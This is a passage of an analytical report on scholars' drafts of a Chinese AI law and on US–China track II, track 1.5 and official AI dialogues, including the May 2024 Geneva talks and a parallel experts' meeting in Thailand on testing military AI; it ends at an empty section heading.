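The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). In 2025, neither the State Council's plan nor that of the NPC Standing Committee, which passes most laws, listed one. The bill disappeared from the plans while the CASS team was publishing version 3.0 of its draft, which is a reason to doubt that the scholars' drafts were an early stage of an official bill.

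The subject came back in 2026, at first as a matter for research. In March the Standing Committee promised in its work report to strengthen "research" on AI legislation, according to the Chinese edition of Global Times. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, also spoke of research, in Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). On 11 May the government published both annual plans, and Legal Daily, a newspaper that covers the justice system, quoted the passages on AI. The State Council would "accelerate" comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and would schedule a review if circumstances allowed. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, told the paper that this put AI among the preparatory items, which have no fixed date.

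In the full interview, Zhi described China's path as making rules for separate fields first, gaining experience from local rules and court cases, and passing a unified AI law when conditions were ripe. Zhou Hui, whose team had published a complete draft of a national law three years earlier, also works at CASS, so one scholar's view on AI legislation can't be taken as the academy's.

Officials became more definite on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Separate laws would cover data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin, the Chinese business news outlet that reported her remarks, added that China still had no unified national law on AI. Her rank is modest, but she spoke at an official press conference and her wording followed the State Council's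 plan.

An earlier report on the same commission was less reliable. On 31 July the technology site IT Home announced in a headline that the commission would speed up the "AI Law", but the article doesn't mention legislation, only a spokesperson's remarks on Chinese models and on monitoring risks. He may well have mentioned a law, but an analyst could not have quoted him on it from that article alone.

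As of early December 2026, China has officially promised a comprehensive AI law but has not passed one, and the government has apparently not published a draft. On 6 November, the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, among others, and ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Lawmakers have been addressing AI piecemeal in other legislation. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that they reviewed in August has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports.

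The government had meanwhile regulated a good deal of AI without a comprehensive law:

- Since August 2023, interim measures from seven departments have governed generative AI services.
- Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.
- Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has contained provisions on AI.
- In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance to judges on AI disputes.

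Cities and provinces have also been writing rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook, describes these local governments as exploring approaches that national regulation of AI safety could later follow.

Scholars have kept drafting too. In October 2026 four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published "version 1.0" of their own draft AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) correctly presents it as an expert proposal. Scholars whom Caixin interviewed said that it responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many approvals. The State Council's plan had been public since May, so the scholars needed no inside knowledge to see that a draft would be timely, and its publication less than three weeks before Wang's remarks need not have been a coordinated signal.

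### Who took a draft for China's bill

Foreign writers sometimes described the drafts as China's bill, but less often than one might expect, and usually in a phrase or a headline.

CSET's case matters most because so many English-speaking analysts use its translations. In a note at the top of its translation, CSET calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law that has circulated among legal scholars". That wording suggests that the government wrote the draft and scholars passed it around, but scholars wrote it. The title and list of authors, a few lines down, are accurate.

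The mistake is harder to notice once the text is in a database. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. The title mentions the scholars, but the entry gives the document's status as "proposed", meaning not yet enacted, and refers readers to "the official source for authoritative text". These phrases are probably standard and fit most of the collection well enough. This draft, however, had no official source and nobody had submitted it to the legislature, so a researcher who counted proposed Chinese laws by status could easily have included it by mistake.

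Beijing Normal University made a similar mistake in English. Its *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0 (Expert Draft)”* attributes the draft to China in the headline but to the CASS team in the first sentence.

Some analysts knew that scholars had written the draft and still inferred too much from it. In the DigiChina forum, Qiheng Chen wrote that the CASS draft "suggests China's pipelined AI Law will be a general law" covering both single-purpose and general-purpose models. That may be right, but the draft was weak evidence, since almost anything called an AI law would cover both. Jason Zhou was more careful in the same forum. He noted that the draft was non-governmental, expected a long and complicated process, and suggested reading the text for its structure and the risks it addressed.

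The drafters didn't always discourage readers from treating their drafts as more than the work of a few scholars. Zhang Linghan told Global Times that her group's draft demonstrated "China's proposition and wisdom" in international AI governance. She was also one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, so a foreign reader might understandably think she spoke for more than the draft's seven authors.

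Commercial publishers, whose clients pay for accuracy about legal risk, correctly identified the drafts as the work of scholars. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), attributed the text to the CASS research team and told clients to expect revisions. The regulatory news service MLex attributed the proposal to experts in its headline, *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law*.

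### Which ideas reached official rules

Several provisions in the drafts now have official counterparts, and labelling is the closest match. Zhang's group wanted invisible identifiers in AI-generated content, and visible ones where the public might otherwise be misled. The official rules of September 2025 require visible labels on the content and hidden labels in the file's metadata, as Zhong (2026) explains in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*.

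Officials required labels on AI-generated content before the professors proposed them. Regulations on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023 and required a technical mark, plus a visible one where the public might be confused. The scholars' wording is close to that of the regulations, and the CASS draft requires providers to label such content "in accordance with the relevant national regulations". An analyst who found labelling in the drafts was reading existing policy, and could have predicted just as well from the regulations that labelling would continue.

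The same goes for emergency planning. Both drafts ask regulators to monitor AI risks, issue warnings and prepare for incidents, and in July 2026 the planning commission's spokesperson called for a system to do all three. The Cybersecurity Law has had a chapter on monitoring, warning and emergency response since 2017.

The proposals that had no official precedent have done worse. The officials who promised legislation in 2026 are not reported to have mentioned a National AI Office or a negative list. In 2023 Shi had given a good reason to doubt that the office would be created. Zhou Hanhua and others had once argued for a single agency to protect personal data, but several ministries still shared the job, an arrangement Chinese lawyers call "nine dragons governing water". Zhang's group came closer to what happened, but it had proposed little change and left AI with the existing departments.

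Article 24, its most valuable provision for AI companies, has not become law either. It would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if they named the source and did not unreasonably harm the owner. In October 2026 a lawyer, Zeng Lin, told Zhong that China's copyright law still had no specific provision on AI training. The interim measures of 2023 only require developers to respect intellectual property.

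If the drafts influenced official policy, they most likely did so on open-source AI. Version 1.0 of the CASS draft gave it no special treatment, which Chen criticised at the time. Seven months later Zhang's group excluded free and open-source AI from its draft law. It also exempted providers of open-source foundation models from sharing liability when others misuse the models. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court took a similar position in its guidance. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, that the court let open-source developers avoid liability because they give their work away and cannot control what others do with it.

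The scholars' text preceded the official one by two and a half years, and the idea is fairly specific. But the European Union's AI Act also has exemptions for open-source AI, and by 2026 Chinese companies were publishing many of the world's leading open models, which gave officials a separate reason to protect them. The court's guidance is also narrower. It covers only liability in disputes, whereas Zhang's group would have exempted open-source AI from the whole law. To show that the scholars influenced the court, a researcher would need the court's drafting papers or a member of Zhang's group who took part in the drafting. In 2024 an analyst could at least have marked the exemption as worth watching, because it was new, favoured an industry that Beijing wanted to promote, and didn't require any ministry to give up power.

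## What track II participants can and cannot commit to

Chinese scholars also write texts with Americans in track II talks, where neither government agrees to anything. These texts can look even more official than a professor's draft law, because two delegations meet in private, work through an agenda and publish a glossary or a "consensus agreement". The organisers of two long-running dialogues have published enough to show what the participants can offer each other.

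### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS grew out of a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a conference Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Xiao Qian described how they began at Brookings' online event *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could discuss AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists two private funders for the project, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which was founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest.

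The teams have met about twice a year, usually in third countries, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth, held in Munich in February that year, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). They discussed what "loss of control" over AI means, how to rank AI risks, and how non-state groups might misuse the technology.

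Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said the teams published nothing about it for the first few years. Before the early rounds they sent each other memos, and he thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other doesn't understand these failures, it expects the other to deploy unsafe systems and is tempted to cut corners itself. A memo showing that the other side's experts know the dangers weakens the argument for cutting corners.

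Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, designed scenarios and war games for the talks. At first the teams discussed simple hypothetical cases. Later, when they met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that players couldn't tell which country's AI had caused an accident, which presumably meant they didn't have to defend their own government. The scenarios each team proposed also showed what it considered most dangerous.

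By April 2024 the teams had agreed on several principles, including that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Agreeing to that phrase commits the participants to little until someone defines "appropriate", and definitions became a large part of the teams' work.

Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, reported "consensus on 25 terms". Brookings explained the same month that the American and Chinese teams had compared the definitions published by their governments' agencies and had not tried to merge them. The teams probably agreed on the list of terms and what each side meant by them. There are two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, rather than a shared one. The American team published its first version in August 2024, added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January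 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), both teams proposed 20 risk-related terms at the twelfth round, in February 2025, and each then defined nine.

Xiao and Zhu acknowledged that the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The disagreement shows in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Under "intelligent weapons", the Americans quoted a US government definition of intelligence in unmanned systems, which relies on the idea of autonomous capability, instead of defining a type of weapon. The heading may well have come from the Chinese team and have no close American equivalent. An American negotiator who knew this could avoid arguing over the term.

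The American team also states that none of its definitions is "official or authoritative" and that official policy will supersede them. Even when the experts took a definition from a government document, they chose which document to use, and a ministry can still use a different definition.

### Consensus agreements without signatures

The National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-US Green Fund. Each round produces a document whose title sounds more binding than that of a glossary. The three most relevant to AI are the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023) and the *Consensus Agreements* of 2024 and 2025.

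None of them is signed, but each ends with a list of delegates and their jobs. The 2025 list has 16 Chinese and eight American names. Xu Lin, who chairs the Green Fund, led the Chinese delegation, which included Xiao Qian and her Tsinghua colleague Liang Zheng, as well as people from industry associations and companies. The American leader, Dennis Blair, is a former director of national intelligence but is listed as a professor at the University of North Carolina. The 2024 list includes a serving Chinese official, You Jing, who headed the foreign exchange office of Beijing's municipal bureau of economy and information technology. Strictly speaking, her presence made that round track 1.5, though a city bureau has no power to negotiate national AI policy.

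The delegates addressed their recommendations mainly to the two governments, and in 2023 they asked both to respond. Neither is known to have done so publicly. The fate of the main AI recommendations was mixed:

| Year | Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Start government talks on AI before the AI summit of May 2024 | Officials met in Geneva that month; the presidents had already agreed on talks in November 2023 |
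| 2023 | Write an English–Chinese glossary of AI terms | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published theirs, which they had already begun |
| 2023 | Avoid national-security export restrictions on AI chips | Washington kept its restrictions, though it later allowed some sales |
| 2024 | China should consider an "AI Safety Institute" | Chinese institutions launched a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025 |
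| 2024 | Continue the government talks on AI and add topics | The talks stalled until 2026 |
| 2025 | Start government talks on AI safety, with a focus on compatible testing methods | The presidents agreed on an AI dialogue in May 2026 |
| 2025 | Agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres | No such agreement is known |

None of the matches shows that the delegates influenced either government. They endorsed talks the presidents had already announced, and the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary group was already working by September 2023, three months before the digital-economy delegates recommended a glossary. The call for AI safety talks was so general that many other people were making it too. The recommendations that would have required a government to give up the most, on chips and cyberattacks, had the weakest matches.

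In 2025 the delegates also proposed a high-level dialogue on the risk of losing control of AI that would include leading AI companies and safety experts. The following September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was still urging officials to discuss that risk at their upcoming meeting.

The passages where the delegations couldn't agree are often more informative, because they can show what a delegation was unwilling to endorse. In 2023 only the American team called on China to stop preventing foreign business people from leaving the country, while the Chinese side alone argued that fruitful cooperation on AI would also require agreements on cross-border data and on the scope of chip export controls.

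In a subtler example from the 2025 text, the Chinese participants defended their government's export controls on rare earths as a response to American chip controls, but acknowledged that the measures could reduce China's market share. This fits Wu Guoguang's idea of guided autonomy, because they accepted the government's reason for acting but questioned whether the action would benefit China.

### What a participant can and cannot offer

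Besides agreeing on definitions and joint texts, a participant can take a message home. According to Xiao and Zhu, CISS and Brookings invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments in their own countries. An American who raises an idea in Munich can therefore reasonably expect a written version to reach officials in Beijing, but can't count on anyone senior reading it or replying.

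A participant can also explain what Beijing is likely to reject. In CISS's 2026 report, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic". He doubts that China and America can be open with each other about strategic weapons in the near term, and he advises them to build on principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks. This isn't an official refusal, but an American official who plans to open by proposing inspections would be wise to prepare a second proposal.

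Another meeting is perhaps the easiest thing for participants to offer, and it has some value when official talks have stopped, but they can't guarantee it. Xiao said that American sanctions made the rounds harder to hold, and Xiao and Zhu described the discussions as progressing "haltingly".

Track II participants cannot give authoritative answers about military AI. At the January 2025 event, a journalist from the defence website Breaking Defense asked how the two countries' approaches to it differed. Nobody answered at first. Then Schneider said that no one in the dialogue could "speak directly for either side's military". She added that the United States had published policies on the subject, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. On artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas), Lu Chuanying of the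 Chinese team stressed that his doubts were personal. Xiao later said that other Chinese experts firmly disagreed with Lu, so his view did not represent even the Chinese panel.

The experts also cannot verify anything. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication introduced by Sisson, Colin Kahl explains why verification is hard even for governments. The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and an outside observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspectors would need so much access that each side would fear spying. Kahl suggests smaller steps, such as announcing military exercises that involve AI and exchanging documents on testing procedures. Scholars can draft these measures, but the armed forces would have to carry them out.

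The same publication shows how closely Chinese participants keep to the official line. Melanie Sisson, Kahl, Sun and Xiao each signed a separate part. Xiao gives Beijing's position, writing that China sees American technology controls as attempts to contain its development and preserve American hegemony. Sun is more critical, writing that in many weapons systems supposedly under human control, the human does little more than give formal approval, but he names no country. Readers may suspect that he means Chinese systems as well as American ones, but they can't quote him as saying so.

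### Permission to talk

Chinese scholars generally need permission before they take part in activities with foreign partners. Eric Siyi Zhang's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) describes the system of foreign affairs approval (*waishi shenpi*), under which staff apply for each planned activity to their institution's international office or sometimes to a government authority. In 2019 the education ministry said it was letting 75 leading universities approve some of these activities themselves. This made the procedure shorter, but staff still needed approval.

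Some institutions restrict scholars much more tightly. Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University, belongs to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the leadership. In 2021 he submitted a proposal to it, which the South China Morning Post covered in *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’*. According to Jia, some institutions required two people's approval before a scholar met foreigners and a detailed report afterwards. They also barred scholars from meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year. He said that since the pandemic, scholars had needed approval even for online seminars. The Brookings dialogue, which holds two rounds a year, would just fit within the twice-a-year limit, but its glossary group would have had trouble meeting between rounds.

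An older Hoover Institution report found that Chinese scholars could generally make only one foreign trip a year, and that Chinese hosts needed central approval for a dialogue's topics and foreign participants. One provincial university, the Inner Mongolia University of Technology, told staff not to give interviews or meet "outside parties" abroad without authorisation, according to Deccan Herald's *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees*. Tsinghua seems less restrictive, since CISS sent a team to Munich in February 2026 and Xiao spoke in Geneva a few months later.

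Company experts, whom the digital-economy delegates wanted to bring into the talks, now face similar controls. In 2026 Beijing began requiring some AI specialists at private firms to get approval before going abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, which cites Bloomberg. Some of them previously only had to report their travel plans.

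Mokry writes that after 2016 the authorities tightened their vetting of what scholars publish at home and abroad, as well as the rules on travel and meeting foreigners. A Chinese delegate at a closed meeting may therefore be able to say things that could not appear in the joint text. But the delegate may also have to write a report on the meeting, and the Hoover Institution found that Chinese participants in such dialogues had become less candid.

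These controls conflict with what the leadership has asked of scholars. The 2015 guideline on think tanks told them to take a larger part in international debates and promised simpler rules for foreign exchanges. Jia explained the contradiction in a later proposal, translated in Zichen Wang's *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control*. He wrote that managers get no praise for approving hundreds of successful foreign contacts but are blamed for a single incident, so their safest course is to approve few or none. Jia also complained of "excessive restrictions" on retired officials and asked the authorities to loosen the rules for track II exchanges in particular.

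Attendance therefore gives a foreign analyst much the same kind of evidence as publication. If Chinese scholars keep travelling to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, somebody with authority over them tolerates the subject. Absence is harder to interpret because, as Zhang points out, officials often tightened the rules for domestic reasons, such as the campaign against corruption, so a cancelled visit may have nothing to do with AI.

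### The American side of the table

American participants can't make binding commitments either. Kahl opened the January 2025 event by stressing that the speakers' views were solely their own. As a former under secretary of defence, he knows a good deal about military AI, but he can't share classified information with a Chinese delegation, and his counterparts can't share theirs with him.

Kahl served under President Joe Biden, whose party has been out of power since January 2025. He may well know less about the Trump administration's intentions than Xiao knows about her government's. American delegations often include former officials waiting for the next change of administration, while the Chinese come from state institutions that have worked under the same leader since 2012. A Chinese analyst could read too much into Kahl's remarks as easily as an American could into Xiao's.

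American participants still face much milder limits than their Chinese counterparts. They don't need a ministry's consent to attend, and they can attack their own government's policy in print. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision* describes American specialists on China who censor their own publications and public remarks and take extra care when interviewing people in China. Washington also controls who can enter the United States, and in 2025 the digital-economy delegates asked it to consider approving more conference visas for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors.

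### Deniability, and whether it is only talk

R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for years. In a 2026 Brookings podcast, he said that experts can explore ideas safely because "governments have total deniability in the outcomes". He compared this with the United Nations' expert group on cybersecurity, in which he also took part. Governments could adopt some of that group's conclusions or disregard them.

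A government's deniability in track II talks is not quite total. If officials observe the meetings and receive reports, the government can deny having agreed to a proposal, but it can't plausibly deny having heard of it. Deniability also protects the scholars' government better than the scholars. A ministry can disown an idea that causes trouble, and the professor who suggested it may then struggle to get the next trip approved.

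Deniability makes the results hard for outsiders to interpret. Beijing may ignore a recommendation because it has rejected it or because it is keeping it for later, and it has no reason to credit the experts when it adopts one. A joint text is therefore weak evidence of Chinese policy at the time of publication, even if many well-connected people helped write it.

Sceptics conclude that track II dialogue is only talk, and they have a good case. Participants take this criticism seriously enough that Xiao and her guests spent about six minutes on it in Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). Xiao herself described the progress after more than five years as limited. She said the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts. That is less than trust between governments, and outsiders cannot measure it. People who enjoy these meetings also have an interest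 in finding them useful.

Edelman replied that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies" and depend on outsiders to do that work. He claimed only that track II might supply better ideas, not that it gives better access than official talks. The evidence partly supports this. The experts produced the glossaries, and the two governments had produced nothing similar together on AI. It is less clear whether the experts also deserve some credit for the two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Experts follow leaders as well. According to CISS, the teams took that statement as their starting point at the Dubai round a year later.

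Although useful, the talks can also mislead if a participant oversells them. For example, an American returning from Munich might report that "the Chinese" accept a definition of loss of control, when in fact about 20 Chinese experts were willing, with their government's permission, to discuss one.

### When officials join the meeting

On 25 August 2026 the International Department of the Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held a track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, reports that about 40 people attended. Chinese central and local officials joined scholars from think tanks and universities. The article's opening refers to officials from both countries, but it later describes the American participants only as people from "strategic and business circles", including John Thornton, co-chair of the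 Asia Society's board. If that description is complete, no American officials attended.

Statements at a meeting carry different weight when officials take part. Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, addressed the meeting. His speech is authoritative by Godwin and Miller's ranking, but it didn't commit Beijing to a new measure on AI. Participants discussed AI, but it wasn't among the areas for more cooperation that Liu reportedly listed: trade, public health, agriculture, tourism, contacts between citizens, law enforcement and local government. The suggestion of a regular cooperation mechanism on AI safety came from Wang Yiwei of Renmin University, speaking to Global Times.

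Wang also said that such meetings let participants send assessments and workable proposals to decision-making departments. Track II participants do this too, but at a track 1.5 meeting some of those officials can hear the proposals themselves and ask questions, though they can also decline to answer. The day before, the American delegates had met Wang Huning, China's top political adviser, and in the Xinhua account that Feng quotes, it was the American side that spoke of guarding against the risks of AI.

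## Two US–China meetings in May 2024: officials in Geneva, experts in Thailand

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI. At about the same time, experts from the two countries met in Thailand to discuss how armed forces should test weapons that use AI. The meetings are not known to have been coordinated, but their timing allows a fairly direct comparison of what officials and experts wanted to discuss.

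### The agenda from the unofficial talks

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on the Geneva talks in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. In early April 2024 Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, and Colin Kahl suggested subjects for the officials, based on five years of track II talks with Tsinghua. In their article for Brookings, they recommended discussing:

- military AI, including how human oversight and international law could prevent accidental escalation
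- AI systems that threaten critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, dams and power grids
- AI that helps people develop and release dangerous pathogens
- deepfakes and other AI-made disinformation, including how to clarify matters when a fake from one country spreads in the other

They hoped such talks would lead to confidence-building measures for military AI and to safety measures for advanced systems. They did not mention American export controls on AI chips. They also did not name the danger of AI escaping human control, though their reference to "other shared risks" from advanced systems could have covered it.

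Only Americans signed this agenda. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the article that Xiao and Zhu published on 28 April. They thought officials would discuss general AI governance more readily than military AI, and that the coming American election made military talks even less likely. A day earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had predicted more bluntly that China would "want to complain about U.S. export controls" and that the Americans would want to raise human rights abuses (CNAS, 2024). Its article advised both sides to get past these grievances quickly.

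### Seven hours in Geneva

The officials in Geneva talked for seven hours, with roughly nine people on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry co-chaired the meeting with two Americans, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. The American team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

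Beforehand, American officials tried to lower expectations. They told reporters they were not seeking a joint statement and that their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). Election interference was not specifically on the agenda. An official declined to say whether the two sides might promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but said the Americans would raise China's military use of AI, as Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported.

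The governments' announcements on 13 May already differed. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) gave the subject as "the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese foreign ministry listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last phrase could cover chips. The ministry said both sides had agreed on these subjects, and the Americans had also told reporters to expect some discussion of international governance and of each side's concerns. The two governments therefore had a common agenda on paper, but it was broad enough for each to raise the subjects it chose.

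### The two readouts compared

Both governments published readouts the day after the meeting. The Chinese one appeared on the WeChat blog of Yang's department, and the table quotes it in Geopolitechs' translation. The American quotations come from the White House readout.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the talks | "AI risk and safety" | AI risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern |
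| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professionally, and constructively" |
| What the sides explained | Their approaches to AI safety and risk management | Their views on risks, their governance measures and their use of AI for economic and social development |
| Principles | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and help all countries develop | AI should be people-centred, "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
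| Global rules | Continue building a global consensus on safe AI | The United Nations should take the leading role in a global framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" |
| Future contact | Keep lines of communication open to manage competition | Carry out the San Francisco consensus; strengthen communication with other countries, including the United States |

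The principles are nearly the same. The two governments disagreed more about who should make global rules, and each left the other's complaint out of its own account. The Chinese readout listed one substantive point of agreement, that AI brings both opportunities and risks. Neither government announced a date for another meeting.

The Chinese complaint appears in several English versions. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) refers to a "firm stance" on "restrictions and suppression", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) refers to a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression". The difference is probably due to translation, though an analyst who compared only the English texts might take it for a change of tone. Every version is an authoritative protest against American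 technology restrictions, and none contains a demand or an offer.

On the evidence available, the Chinese delegation took up little of what Hass and Kahl had recommended:

| Recommended subject | What is known about the Chinese side |
|---|---|
| Military AI | Shared the American wish to prevent a computer-triggered nuclear war; nothing reported on other weapons |
| Critical infrastructure | Nothing reported |
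| Pathogens | Nothing reported |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Nothing reported |
| Safety of advanced systems | Explained China's governance measures, but reportedly dismissed fears of runaway AI |

The nuclear item comes from The Japan Times, and neither readout mentions it. The American readout doesn't mention infrastructure, pathogens or deepfakes either, but officials may have discussed them during the seven hours, so the three blank rows call for caution. The claim about runaway AI comes from four people who attended, who told the Los Angeles Times two years later that the Chinese had treated American concerns as academic (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

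### The experts in Thailand

The main account of the Thailand meeting is DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. It relies on two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an anonymous former senior official. Both gave interviews beforehand and asked the reporter to hold the article until the meeting was over, so they described their plans and what earlier rounds had been like, but not what happened in Thailand. The article doesn't name the organiser or any Chinese participant.

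The series had turned to AI in about 2018. According to the former official, the Chinese participants had wanted to discuss broad principles, and the Americans used role-play to show why these were not enough. In one exercise, an imaginary country's weapon hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot because the weapon's algorithm had failed. The participants soon realised that nobody would believe it was an accident. To be believed, a country would need to show how it had tested the weapon and investigate the failure in a way others could trust.

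The experts spent a long time on definitions before they could work on testing. Shanahan said the two sides had been "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until they wrote their definitions down. Some conversations were unpleasant. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level, and the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident. He replied, "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

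In Thailand the Americans hoped to finalise proposed standards for testing military AI, including how to investigate an accident and keep a faulty weapon out of service until it was fixed. They also planned to start work on generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. The last subject resembled the pathogens item in the Brookings agenda, but otherwise the experts' programme was much narrower than either government's in Geneva.

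In December 2024, after nearly two years of track II discussions, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper with 22 recommended practices, summarised in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Its recommendation that governments consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" with military AI closely resembles what the Americans took to Thailand. The white paper probably came from the same dialogue as the Thailand meeting, though neither the summary nor DefenseScoop's article confirms it.

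### Why the Geneva talks disappointed the Americans

The usual explanation is that the delegations didn't match. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. He adds that the United States rejected a "chips for safety" trade that would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Geopolitechs reports that Americans complained privately that the Chinese team leaned towards diplomats and general policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts.

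The delegation lists support this account only in part. China's included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, so Yang's team was not all diplomats, although a technical ministry can easily send a generalist. The American co-chairs were policy officials too. China did not list its commerce ministry, which would probably attend a serious negotiation over trade restrictions, so the Chinese officials may have come mainly to register a protest.

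Experts were a mixed guide to official priorities. The Thailand group and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had both concentrated on weapons, which hardly appear in the public record of Geneva. But Chinese experts had also given useful warnings. Xiao and Zhu were right that governance would be easier to discuss than military AI, and the Chinese delegates had included a passage on chip export controls in the 2023 digital-economy agreement. An American official who had read both texts could have anticipated most of the Chinese readout. The Hass and Kahl agenda was less helpful because it set out what two Americans thought the governments should discuss.

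These experts had, however, given officials little guidance on runaway AI. Three weeks after the Geneva meeting, Xu and Sun (2024) observed in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. The Chinese academics who knew the American participants best therefore could not necessarily say how seriously Beijing took the risk of losing control of AI.

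The experts may also have been talking to the wrong part of the government. This explanation is weak for the Brookings dialogue, because Fu Ying, who helped start it, came from the foreign ministry, which led the Chinese team in Geneva. It fits the Thailand meeting much better. The American participants had met Pentagon officials before they left and planned to report back to them, but neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces for Geneva. Even if the experts had agreed on standards for testing weapons, the officials responsible for those weapons apparently weren't in Geneva.

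Hass blames the preparation. On a Brookings podcast in July 2026, he called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. He had co-written an agenda that the governments largely didn't follow, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the announcements of 13 May support his account. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (June 2024) describes "months of preparations" leading up to the presidents' commitment in November 2023, which leaves open how much work officials did on the agenda afterwards.

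The two governments had different priorities, and this probably mattered more than bad preparation. The Americans had ruled out negotiating over technology restrictions before they left, so they presumably expected the Chinese to bring them up. More preparatory meetings might have revealed that Beijing regarded runaway AI as a theoretical problem, and the Americans could then have opened with a different subject. But those meetings would not have made the Chinese more worried about runaway AI or the Americans more willing to discuss chips.

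### Whether anyone used the expert talks as a forecast

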